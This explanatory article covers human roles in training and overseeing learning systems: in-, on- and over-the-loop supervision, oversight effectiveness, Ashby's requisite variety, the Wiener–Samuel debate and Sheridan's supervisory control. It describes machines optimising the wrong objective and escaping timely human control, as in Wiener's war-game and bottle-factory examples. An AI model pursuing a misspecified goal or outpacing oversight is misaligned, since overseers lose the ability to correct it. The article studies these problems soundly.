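# Human involvement in training and supervising AI learning systems

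## The roles people play in systems that learn

People help to make AI systems by supplying the examples and judgements from which the systems learn. They then supervise the systems by approving what they do, watching them and stopping them when they go wrong. Researchers have studied this work since the 1940s, first with automatic controllers and aircraft, later with programs that learn from data, and most recently with language models. The phrase "human in the loop" is now used loosely for nearly all of it.

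### A loan model and its feedback loop

In a feedback loop, a system acts, measures the effect and uses the measurement to adjust its next action. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. The room warms or cools, and the thermostat measures the temperature again. The sensor sends information to the controller, which sends instructions to the heater.

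A learning system changes its own rule in response to data, unlike a thermostat, whose rule is fixed. Suppose a bank wants a program to score loan applications. The bank supplies tens of thousands of old applications with a record of who repaid. During training, a procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until the scores fit those outcomes reasonably well, so no programmer has to specify how much a missed phone bill should count. Operation, which engineers also call "inference", begins when the bank fixes the parameters and uses them to score new applicants.

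Repayments arrive over months and years, and the bank closes the feedback loop when it retrains the model on them. The feedback is incomplete because the bank never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

A careless approval during operation affects one applicant, while a labelling habit during learning, such as treating every late payment as a default, affects every score the model later gives. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, accept the word "loop" for learning but reject it for operation, because an application goes in and a decision comes out, with no feedback like that from a robot's motors to its sensors. They are right about a single application, but supervision of the lending department as a whole can still form a loop. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, model supervision this way. People monitor the system,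 assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then monitor again to see what the intervention changed.

### Seven jobs at the bank

Three of the jobs are part of training. A labeller attaches the right answer to an example, such as marking a scanned payslip as genuine or forged, or deciding whether a borrower who paid eleven months late counts as a defaulter. A demonstrator does the task while the program records it. For example, an experienced underwriter works through a hundred messy files, and the program learns to imitate which documents she asks for and in what order. A rater judges output from another person or a program. He might read two draft letters explaining a refusal and pick the better one. The training procedure turns many such choices into a score that the model is trained to raise. Rating suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one.

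Once the model is in use, an approver signs each loan before the money is paid out. A monitor watches decisions as they are made and steps in if something looks wrong, such as a run of refusals for applicants from one postcode. An auditor reviews the records afterwards, thousands at a time. Somebody also needs the authority and the means to switch the model off, and a plan for handling the applications that will then build up. One employee may hold several of these jobs.

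An auditor can find patterns across decisions that an approver cannot. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, created a synthetic log of 6,000 accounts managed by a loan-servicing program that guesses each borrower's sex from the name. They planted a bias in the log and tested whether an audit would detect it. The audit found that, at equal risk, the program proposed adverse action, such as a freeze or a referral to collection, 6.0 percentage points more often for accounts it classified as women's. An employee approving those proposals one by one would have seen a series of plausible cases. Because the data are synthetic, the exercise demonstrates a method but does not show how common such a bias is in real lending.

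### Who controls the learning

*Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images* (Vázquez-Lema, Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues, 2024) divides human-in-the-loop learning by who controls it.

In active learning, the program chooses which examples a person should label. The bank's model might send the underwriter only the applications whose scores fall close to the cut-off, so that her time improves the model as much as possible. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) uses the term "oracles" for people in this role, who answer the questions the system picks.

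Machine teaching gives control to the expert, who needs no training in machine learning. Our underwriter might assemble files from farmers who receive one large payment a year, to teach the model that irregular income can be reliable. Interactive machine learning lies between the two. The underwriter corrects the model, looks at what changed, and corrects it again. Vázquez-Lema and colleagues also place in this category reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human judgements about a language model's outputs steer its further training. Wilson and colleagues hold that interactive learning systems are far from deployment in consequential settings, which is hard to reconcile with the use of RLHF in language models.

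A real project can mix these arrangements, with the program choosing the file and the underwriter choosing which line of it to correct. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) therefore recommends asking who makes each choice instead of putting one label on the whole application. It also warns that some programs treat the teacher's choice of example as a hint, and the benefit can vanish if the teacher doesn't choose the way the program assumes. An underwriter who picked the farmers because their files were on top of the pile would mislead such a program.

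Expert input doesn't always help either. In the breast cancer project, a pathologist reviewed and corrected 19 images that a model had divided into tissue types, and his corrections led to a better model. The team then asked him to point out the areas that should matter for classifying the cancer's genetic subtype, but this did not improve classification. This was one pathologist and one dataset, but the researchers sensibly suggest that some problems are hard for experts too. For example, an underwriter who can't tell from a file which applicant will lose a job next year can't teach a model to do it.

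### In, on and over the loop

For systems in operation, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define the human in the loop as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision", but call their own definition misleading because people affect these systems in many other ways. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a sharper test, which amounts to asking what happens if the person does nothing. If a loan isn't issued until a loan officer signs, she is in the loop. If it is issued automatically unless she objects, she is on the loop, though her screen might look the same in both cases.

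A person over the loop sets the maximum loan and the minimum score, and later reviews aggregate results. Usage of the term is unsettled. Singapore's official guidance, the PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, uses both "over" and "on" for a supervisor who can take control. Baum and Laux count both periodic review and limits fixed in advance as varieties of "on". Keeping the terms separate is useful in practice because someone who set the limits months ago, unlike a supervisor watching decisions as they are made, can't step in to help an individual applicant.

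| Position | If the person does nothing | Cost in time | Can catch | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The loan waits | Attention to every application, and a delay for every applicant | A wrong decision before it takes effect | Patterns across cases; almost everything, once approval becomes a reflex |
| On the loop | The loan goes out | Continuous watching, with few interventions | Sudden faults and odd cases, if there is time to act | Errors that look ordinary; whatever happens during a lapse of attention |
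| Over the loop | Loans go out within the set limits | Occasional longer reviews | Unequal treatment, slow drift, badly chosen limits | Harm to an individual before the next review |

The first row takes more human time than one might expect. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a reviewer who handles some three hundred proposals a day. Over eight hours without a break, that leaves 96 seconds for each, enough to read a summary but not to check a payslip against a bank statement. They propose combining the positions according to the stakes. At our bank, a committee over the loop would decide whether to use the model at all, a monitor on the loop would oversee the daily run, and a person in the loop would sign off on loans above a certain value or to vulnerable applicants. The PDPC likewise ties the degree of human involvement to the probability and severity of harm, and adds that a human in the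 loop isn't feasible in high-speed financial trading.

In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly everyone described in-the-loop review as today's default, and many expected a move to on-the-loop supervision. One interviewee, speaking of the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and then gradually taken out as confidence grew. Part of the evidence for taking them out will be a long record of reviewers agreeing with the machine, but that record could mislead because reviewers who have stopped reading the output also agree with it.

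### Three traditions behind one phrase

Some of the confusion over "human in the loop" comes from the term's history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and the person's role differs among these fields.

In aviation, a pilot is expected to be able to prevent an accident, so she has to know what the aircraft is doing and stay practised enough to take over from the automation. The debate on weapons is about who authorises force. A US Department of Defense directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the directive separates semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets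 that an operator has selected, from supervised autonomous weapons, which can select targets themselves but which an operator can override.

An annotator supplies information to a machine learning system but needs no authority, and may never learn what the system is for. A bank could therefore truthfully claim to have a human in the loop on the basis that a contractor labelled payslips two years ago, even though an applicant who hears the phrase pictures an officer reading her file.

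These roles also need different working conditions. A labeller can be productive at a steady, fast pace, a monitor needs spare attention, and an approver needs time and enough authority to refuse. Users of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) now have all three roles at once. Mitchell and colleagues report that frequent requests for permission lead these users to stop paying close attention to what they approve.

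### What counts as oversight

Gaube and colleagues set out to define effective human oversight, partly because Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight for high-risk systems. Their working definition is a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Under this definition, a bank clerk who happens to notice a strange refusal has done something useful, but the bank has no oversight until it assigns somebody the task, trains them and gives them a place in the organisation.

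Human oversight can be effective in three increasingly demanding ways. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. For example, a loan officer might take over an application because the applicant has no credit history. Error detection is harder because the officer must pick out the wrong decisions among many that look equally confident. The most demanding is synergy, where the person and the system together must do better than either would alone.

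A hypothetical example shows the difference between the last two. Suppose the model gets 100 of 1,000 applications wrong, and an officer working alone would get 150 wrong. When she reviews the model's decisions, she corrects 60 of its errors, which is good detection, but she also overturns 80 correct decisions. Together they make 120 errors, fewer than the officer would make alone but more than the model would. To reach synergy, she must also recognize which of the model's decisions to leave unchanged.

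Whether an overseer can do any of this depends on her surroundings. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the relevant information is available, whether she can notice it and reads it correctly, and whether she can then act and has a workable action to take. An officer who sees only a score of 540 will not discover that somebody mistyped the applicant's income. Gaube and colleagues also propose dividing oversight into at least three layers: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight by people who can retrain or redesign the model, and compliance oversight by people who enforce rules and contracts.

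Baum and Laux, who helped write that framework, define the role more strictly. They place an overseer, as such, outside the process, so an officer who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop but isn't overseeing it. The same person can hold both roles, but loses some critical distance. Where a bank can't avoid combining the roles, they suggest an independent reviewer at a higher layer, or a design that shows the officer where her judgement differs from independent benchmarks.

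### The claims at issue

Supporters of human involvement claim that people make systems more accurate by correcting errors, and safer by stopping them before they do harm. They also claim that people bring systems closer to human values, since a rater can express preferences that nobody has managed to write down as a rule, and that involving people makes somebody answerable. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) notes that the human in the loop is often seen as a guarantee of accountability, but distinguishes the caseworker who oversees individual decisions from the strategic decision-maker who settles values and long-term policy. At a bank, for example, an officer may sign loan refusals under a cut-off that a director chose, so if the cut-off is at fault, the person who signed is not the one responsible for it. Crootof and colleagues list nine kinds of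 role, and some of them, such as protecting dignity or adding friction, could justify having a human reviewer even if the reviewer doesn't make decisions more accurate.

Critics reply that people are slow and expensive. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, argues that general-purpose AI delivers the promised automation only to the extent that human oversight is relaxed. A person using a narrow tool decides whether one score makes sense in context, but a general-purpose system takes over the analysis itself, and checking an analysis can mean repeating it. The argument is strongest where checking takes about as much work as doing the task. Comparing a stated income with a bank statement is much quicker than assessing a whole application, so a bank can keep that check and most of the saving.

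The other criticisms concern how carefully the bank's reviewers work. Reviewers drift into approving by habit, and, as Gaube and colleagues acknowledge, they can add errors and biases of their own. Wilson and colleagues suspect that many of these people are there for show. They call this "humanwashing", after greenwashing, and advise anyone who meets the phrase "human in the loop" to ask whether it refers to learning or to decisions, and what evidence there is that the person has any effect. Their case is more an argument about language than a measurement. They still propose to survey how often reviewers override the machine and how often they simply go along with it.

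## Regulating complex systems and the first dispute over learning machines, 1948–1970

In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, which treated control in machines and living organisms as a single subject. Researchers who took up the subject asked what any controller must be able to do, whether it is a thermostat, an animal or a person. By 1960 they were also arguing about what happens when a machine learns.

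### Regulation

A regulator senses the state of a system, compares it with the desired state, and acts to keep disturbances from reaching whatever has to stay stable. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, give the example of a hunter shooting at a passing pheasant. The hunter's brain is the regulator, and the bird and the gun are the system. The disturbances include the angle of the bird's flight, the wind, the light and how the hunter is standing. He regulates well if he hits the bird whatever the disturbance.

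A regulator can respond to errors or to their causes. When a cow's blood temperature falls, part of its brain makes the body generate more heat, but this happens only after the blood has cooled. In an icy wind, the cow's skin detects the cold and its body produces heat before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby consider control by error inferior because some variation always remains, while control by cause can in principle be perfect. Control by cause also requires more knowledge. A bank that tightens its lending after defaults have risen is reacting to an error. To act on the cause, its staff would have to know that the town's main employer is about to close and how that will affect repayments.

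### How many responses a regulator needs

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, had already found a limit on what regulators can do, which he called the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956). "Variety" here means the number of different possibilities. A small table is enough to derive the law. Suppose any of six disturbances can occur, and the regulator sees which one it is before choosing between two responses. The letters in the table are the outcomes.

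| Disturbance | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d |
| 2 | b | e |
| 3 | c | f |
| 4 | d | a |
| 5 | e | b |
| 6 | f | c |

The aim is to have as few different outcomes as possible. A regulator that always gives response A allows all six outcomes. One that gives A to the first three disturbances and B to the others allows only outcomes a, b and c.

No policy can reduce the number of outcomes below three. Each letter appears only once in each column, so a single outcome can result from at most two disturbances, one through each response. Six disturbances therefore produce at least three outcomes. *Ashby Ch 11*, a summary of the relevant chapter of Ashby's book, gives the general rule that with r disturbances and c responses, at least r/c outcomes remain.

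Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction. In base 2 they measure variety in bits, where one bit is a choice between two possibilities. Here log2 6 − log2 2 = log2 3, or about 1.58 bits. The regulator needs more responses to reduce the variety of the outcomes any further. Ashby later realised that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had proved a similar result about messages. *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958) connects the law to Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove.

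The result depends on the condition that no outcome appears twice in a column. In practice many disturbances fade without any response, as when thick walls keep a room warm through a short cold spell. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this buffering and subtracts a further term for it:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − K

If each outcome could appear up to three times in a column, K would be log2 3, and two responses might be enough to hold six disturbances to a single outcome. Without K, the law is false in general, but people often quote it that way, as a rule that a controller must have at least as much variety as whatever disturbs it. A bacterium has only two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

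### The supervisor with two buttons

The law also suggests a limit on what human supervision can contribute, though this is an inference and not part of Ashby's derivation. A loan officer who can only approve or reject contributes at most one bit per decision. If she reviews 300 applications in a day, she contributes at most 300 bits, about as much as 38 typed characters at eight bits each. She contributes less if her answers are predictable. On Shannon's measure, an officer who approves 98% of applications supplies about 0.14 bits per decision on average, and one who approves everything supplies none.

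A one-bit veto can still be enough to prevent a loss wherever stopping is safe. Rejection keeps the money in the bank whether the problem is a forged payslip, a mistyped income or a wrong interest rate. The "reject" column of the table therefore repeats a single outcome, so the minimum of three doesn't apply.

The power to stop a decision is much less useful where stopping does harm. If an applicant is refused a loan because somebody mistyped their income, the officer can block the refusal but can't approve the loan. Two more buttons, one to correct a figure and one to ask for a document, would double her capacity to two bits. They would help her little if she saw only a score, because she would also need information to choose between them. Principia Cybernetica Web gives a second reading of the law, in which the information available to a regulator limits how much appropriate selection it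 can perform.

### Does a regulator have to be a model?

In 1970, Ashby and Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois, published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." The theorem they proved is narrower than the title suggests.

Conant and Ashby measure a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes become more numerous and more evenly spread. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator produces outcomes with lower entropy. They assume that events in the system occur with fixed probabilities, and they describe a regulator by how likely it is to take each action in response to each event.

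All the actions that an optimal regulator takes in response to a given event must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, one could lower the entropy by shifting a little probability from one action to the other, in whichever direction makes the two outcomes' probabilities more unequal, so the regulator would not be optimal. The regulator can therefore drop all but one of the actions without loss, which leaves a rule that assigns one action to each event. Mathematicians call such a rule a mapping, and this mapping is the "model" of the title.

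The obvious objection is that this definition of "model" requires very little. Most people expect a model to represent how something works, so that they can use it to predict what will happen next. A list with two entries, "cold: heating on" and "warm: heating off", can't be used to predict anything, but it qualifies. If the same action were best for every event, a switch stuck in one position would qualify too. Entropy also doesn't measure whether an outcome is good, so a controller that held a room at exactly 45 degrees all year would get a perfect score.

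Conant and Ashby knew that their result depended heavily on its definitions. They remark that almost any claim can be made true by adjusting the definitions, but argue that their choice picks out a case worth stating. They also accept that more complicated regulators can be just as successful without being models. Yet they conclude that anyone designing a regulator must now make a model, and that the brain must learn by modelling its environment. These conclusions go further than a mapping from events to actions can support.

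The theorem supports the claim that a loan officer's rule has to distinguish between situations that call for different actions, but not the stronger claim that she needs to understand how the scoring program works. The best rule also changes when the probabilities do, so one that worked well for the bank in a boom may fail in a recession.

### A program that beat its author

In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, wrote a program that found a better rule by itself. He gave it the rules of checkers (draughts), a "sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features that might matter (Samuel, 1959, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*). The sense of direction was a small adjustment to the scores that made the program prefer a quick win to a slow one. He didn't specify how much each feature should count, or even whether it was good or bad.

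The program looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and worked backwards to the best move, assuming that its opponent would also play well. The score was a weighted sum of the features. Wiener later gave an example in which the weights for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces change from 9:4:4 to 10:3:2. A move that gains two points of command and nothing else scores 18 under the old weights and 20 under the new ones. A move that gains one point of command, one of mobility and two of pieces drops from 21 to 17. The program therefore switches from the second move to the first, although the rules of the game and the features are the same.

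To find good weights, Samuel had two copies of the program play each other, an early case of self-play. One copy adjusted its weights during play and the other kept them fixed. If the adjusting copy won, the other copy adopted its weights. After eight or ten hours of play, the program played better than Samuel, who was no expert. Good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", with weak openings and endings.

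### Wiener's warning

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) used Samuel's program to argue against a belief he thought was common among the public. The belief was that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, so it must always remain open to their interference. Wiener had given the article as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* published it in May 1960.

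Wiener's evidence is the checkers program. If it defeats its programmer, the programmer can't have foreseen all its moves, and to that extent it has escaped his "completely effective control". Wiener grants that people may be able to work out the behaviour of any machine sooner or later, but he sees no reason why they should do so in less time than the machine takes to act. Criticism may therefore come long after it could have made a difference. He compares this to a driver who reacts to what he sees only after the car has hit the wall.

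An off switch helps only if somebody knows when to use it. Wiener compares the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have perfectly good muscles and motor nerves but can't stand up because he no longer senses his body's position. People in charge of a fast machine could likewise have a working switch but lack the information they need to use it. His industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, surrounded by bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

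The factory example supports the point about information better than the point about speed. Six months was long enough that an owner who counted his stock every month would have been fine. The owner cared about sales but had told the factory to maximise something else, and he had no measurement of sales.

Wiener expected that learning machines would one day decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They couldn't learn from real wars, because enough wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity first, and the weapons would change in the meantime. They would have to learn from war games, as staff officers do. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Where people can't intervene in time, Wiener concluded, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which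 we really desire".

### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* that September. In the passages quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will". He argues that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer has specified. Except in rare malfunctions, he says, only what people put into a machine comes out, and it does nothing until someone has told it how to proceed. He thinks anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

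*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in *Fortune*, gives a fuller account of Samuel's position. Samuel said the program won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years, and that it used no information or technique that people couldn't know. He expected programs that would rewrite their own rules, and even design other machines, but only once people had shown them how. Teaching a machine to be intelligent would take more understanding than the machine would have, he argued, so people would stay ahead of machines. He allowed one exception, a machine as complex as the brain, but thought building a reasonable copy was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night.

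Much of this misses Wiener's argument, which doesn't require a machine with a will. The bottle factory has no intentions of its own and ruins its owner by following its instructions perfectly. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, a book he completed in 1963, Wiener compares learning machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants exactly what people ask for and not what they meant. He also accepts, in one sense, the objection that the designer has built in all of the machine's intelligence, but replies that if Samuel had foreseen all the program's new habits, he should have had no trouble beating it.

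Wiener records that Samuel could defeat the program again after some instruction and practice, though Burck reported in 1964 that it now beat him consistently. The two accounts may describe different stages of the program. Either way, Samuel's initial recovery counts in his favour, because it shows that a person can sometimes catch up with a learning machine when there is time to study it and losing a game does no harm.

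### Which parts held up

Samuel's claim that people must show a machine how to proceed has held up least well. His own program had already put it in doubt, since he never told it how to weigh the features. Later learning systems need even less instruction. The builders of a neural network usually supply examples and a measure of success, and training finds a method that they may be unable to describe. They didn't have to understand a skill better than the machine would, or copy the brain, so it turned out not to matter much that Samuel thought copying the brain was unlikely to succeed.

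Samuel was right that a machine's purposes come from people. They choose the measure of success, the training data and how to use the system, and blaming a machine's "will" for a bad result can hide those choices. The owner of the bottle factory, or whoever programmed it for him, chose maximum productivity as the goal. Samuel was also more realistic about his program than Wiener, who thought that a little more work on the endgame might bring it close to master level. In 1967, in a sequel to his first paper, Samuel reported that it still couldn't outplay the masters.

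Wiener's worry about purposes has lasted better than anything else in the exchange. Russell (2022), a computer scientist, argues in *If We Succeed* that the usual way of building AI, in which a system optimises a fixed and known objective, will become untenable in real-world applications because people find it hard to specify objectives completely and correctly. His argument is close to what Wiener wrote 62 years earlier, though it is a judgement about where the field is heading, and no experiment settles it.

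His point about understanding has become stronger too. Samuel could have printed out his program's weights and read them in one sitting, but nobody can do that with the billions of parameters in a language model. Whether criticism comes too late depends more on the setting. In a game, or at a bank that holds each payment for a day, people have time to check. Burck describes a warning by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler that military computers would react so fast that the people nominally making the judgements wouldn't have time to make them. Burck thought their case was one-sided, because it rested on supposition and assumed that people would take the worst possible course, but he conceded that they had a point.

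Samuel never came to share Wiener's concern. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later attitude an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears "largely unjustified". He noted that computers had mostly been used to store and process information, and had done a great deal of good. But few computers in 1981 learned anything, and Wiener's warning was about machines that learn and that people can't stop in time. Two decades of using computers for tasks like payroll and airline bookings therefore provided little evidence for or against his warning.

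### Wiener's place for the person

*God and Golem* also contains practical proposals. Wiener observed that people usually get what they want by checking their progress and turning back if necessary, so the feedback passes through them, and he wanted to keep it that way. He wrote that he would hate to ride in the first automatic car unless it had a handle he could use to take over if he found himself heading for a tree.

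Wiener had less confidence in fail-safe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, as when a pump empties itself instead of exploding. They are useful against a danger engineers understand, but of little value against one nobody has recognised. The handle has the same limit, though Wiener doesn't mention it, because it only helps a passenger who can see the tree.

Wiener doubted that linguists could write down rules for a good translation, so he proposed that an expert translator criticize the machine's work and teach it through exercises, as a schoolteacher teaches pupils. The machine could offer several versions of a sentence and let the expert choose, which is close to what raters now do in RLHF. In time it might need only an occasional refresher course. Wiener thought that even then a translation office would have to keep a linguist whose judgement it could trust, but that this person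 could handle much more text.

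## Supervisory control: directing a computer that does the controlling, 1951–2000

Engineers who designed cockpits and control rooms in the 1950s had to decide which parts of a job to give to a machine, a more immediate problem than Wiener's. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, writing about air traffic control, listed what people and machines each did better. People were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, and using judgement. Machines were better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, repeating a routine, calculating, and doing several things at once. The Fitts list suggests dividing a job into tasks and giving each one to the person or the machine, whichever does it better.

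The method needs measurements of how well people and machines do each task, and Fitts and his colleagues knew that these would have to be collected. Jamieson and Skraaning recount in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that Price reviewed such methods in 1985, found the data still missing, and thought they would probably never exist. Jordan had argued in 1963 that the problem was faulty concepts, not missing facts. He thought that people and machines complement each other, so it is wrong to compare them as competitors on every task. The list is little help with a task that a person and a machine have to do together.

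### Arms at a distance

Operating a remote manipulator was a task of that kind. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, tells the early history of these devices in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*. Around 1945, Raymond Goertz at Argonne National Laboratory developed a pair of linked arms for handling radioactive material. The operator moved one arm, the "master", and a mechanical linkage made the other, the "slave", copy the movement inside a sealed room. Motors soon replaced the linkage, and television replaced the window the operator had looked through, so the operator could be any distance away.

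A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the moon, so an operator on Earth who moves a remote-controlled arm there sees the result at least 2.6 seconds later. If she corrects continuously, she is responding to out-of-date errors, and the arm overshoots. Operators learned to move a little, wait, look, and move again. A job with twenty such moves involves at least 52 seconds of waiting. Feeding the arm's contact forces back to the operator's hand makes control harder, because the delayed force pushes the hand that is steering and can make the system unstable. Sheridan reports that laboratory experiments had revealed the problem of delay by 1965, and that the lunar lander Surveyor then demonstrated it on a real mission.

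In 1967 William Ferrell and Sheridan proposed putting a computer beside the remote arm. The person would send goals to the computer, which would sense, compare and correct on the spot. The person would then wait out the delay once for each instruction instead of once for each movement. The arrangement would help even without a delay, because a nearby computer can tighten a slipping grip sooner than a distant person can.

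### The supervisor's five jobs

Ferrell and Sheridan took the name "supervisory control" from an analogy with a manager supervising subordinates. Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984) gives a strict definition and a broad one. In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then, and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through sensors, motors and the task. In the broad sense, the computer only has to turn a person's commands into detailed actions, or turn raw data into a useful display, without reacting to the results by itself. In both cases, the person sees everything through the computer and may not know which kind she is supervising. When conditions change, only a computer with its own feedback can respond before she does.

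The supervisor has five jobs. If she is responsible for a robot arm that services an undersea pipeline, she plans which valves to close and in what order, then teaches the computer how to close them. She monitors the work and makes small adjustments, intervenes if the arm jams, and learns from what happened so that the next plan is better. Monitoring and adjusting repeat quickly, an intervention leads to new instructions after a longer interval, and learning changes the plans more slowly still.

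Supervisory control can also be very simple. Sheridan and Hennessy include the case of an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to override an automatic process.

A supervisor also has to decide how far to trust the machine, and her decision depends on how trustworthy it seems to her. If she trusts it too little, she spends her time checking details and may end up doing the job herself. She can also trust it too much. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a 1982 study by Wood in which relative novices handed a task to a computer although they had evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves.

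### Sharing control and trading it

A person and a computer share control when both act on the same task at the same time. For example, the computer keeps a cup upright while the operator moves the arm that holds it. They trade control when one hands the task to the other, as when a pilot switches on the autopilot and later switches it off.

In *Superman*, Brooks and Sheridan turned this distinction into a design rule that the operator should be able to forget the equipment and concentrate on the task when control is shared, but should be unable to miss the change when control is traded. Their own system therefore gave the operator's arm a small jerk whenever it returned control to her. The choice between shared and traded control is still debated for cars, as in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022), which discusses it in connection with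 the pitfalls of automation.

### Teaching an arm to remove a nut

In the late 1970s, Thurston Brooks built SUPERMAN, short for "supervisory manipulation", with Sheridan at MIT. The system was meant for undersea work and used an Argonne master-slave arm and a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory. In 1979, twelve years after Ferrell and Sheridan's proposal, the manual controls available to the ocean industry ranged from simple switches to master-slave arms with force feedback.

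To teach SUPERMAN to remove a nut, the operator moved the arm and pressed buttons:

1. She declared the program "relative", so that it would work on a nut in any position.
2. She placed the hand on the nut, recorded the position and set the strength of the grip.
3. She turned the hand half a circle and recorded that position too.
4. She told the arm to pull back a little, and added a force test. If the pull met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm would return, let go and repeat the turn. If it met less, the nut was free.

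A separate program dropped the nut in a box, and she could join the two programs and assign the result to one button. From then on she steered the hand to a nut, pressed the button and watched. The screen listed the commands, and a pointer moved down the list as the arm worked.

The same person did the teaching and the supervising here. She demonstrated the turn, chose the force limit, tested the program one line at a time, and stood by while it ran. Having written the force test, she was well placed to know what to watch for. If the hand slipped off the nut, for example, the pull would meet no resistance, and the program would carry on as if it had succeeded.

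### Taking over

The operator could press a stop button, cut the power with a red panic button, or take over by pulling on the master arm. Taking over was harder than with an autopilot. A pilot's stick commands a rate of change, so the aircraft continues from wherever it is, but a master arm commands a position. The master stayed frozen while the program moved the slave, so a sudden handover would have made the slave jump.

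Brooks and Sheridan rejected making the master follow along, because some of the movements were too complicated for a person's hand to follow. Instead, the computer preserved the mismatch at the moment of takeover and then gradually removed it. Until the mismatch was gone, a movement of the operator's hand could send the slave in an unexpected direction. Removing it too quickly would disturb her, but doing so too slowly would leave her with a misaligned arm throughout the emergency.

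Brooks and Sheridan tested takeover with two people, who had to seize control of a moving arm and steer it around an imaginary wall. Both were about two seconds faster on average, and more accurate, with the gradually realigned master than with a joystick. With the joystick, one strayed as far as 7.2 inches from the best path and the other 3.5 inches. Brooks and Sheridan attributed this partly to reaction time. Two subjects are too few to settle which control is better, but the test shows that a working takeover control doesn't guarantee a smooth takeover.

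### What SUPERMAN gained

The main experiments compared supervisory control with four kinds of manual control on six tasks, including fetching a tool, opening a valve and digging. Brooks and Sheridan concluded that supervisory control improved on every manual method except a master-slave arm with force feedback. Their results are a little less favourable, because a master-slave arm without force feedback was also faster than supervisory control at digging and sorting samples.

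Supervisory control usually reduced errors, and untrained operators gained more from it than trained ones. It also introduced a new kind of error, in which operators pressed the wrong button and sent a sample to the wrong bucket.

The times covered finding the object and running the program but not writing it, which favours the computer on a job done only once. On the other hand, the experiments included no signal delay, the condition for which Ferrell and Sheridan had proposed the method, and a delay would have slowed the manual controls most. The sample was small, and Brooks was the only subject for the valve and digging tasks.

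Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, describe a division of labour in which the operator handles the unpredictable parts of a task and the machine handles the well-defined ones. Unlike the Fitts list, this division depends on how well engineers understand the task, not on whether the human or the machine performs it better. Sheridan admitted that "we hope the human supervisor will take care of what we don't understand". In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined the problems with that hope.

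### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed a scale for how much of a decision the computer takes over. Later writers usually give it in this form:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one action |
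| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

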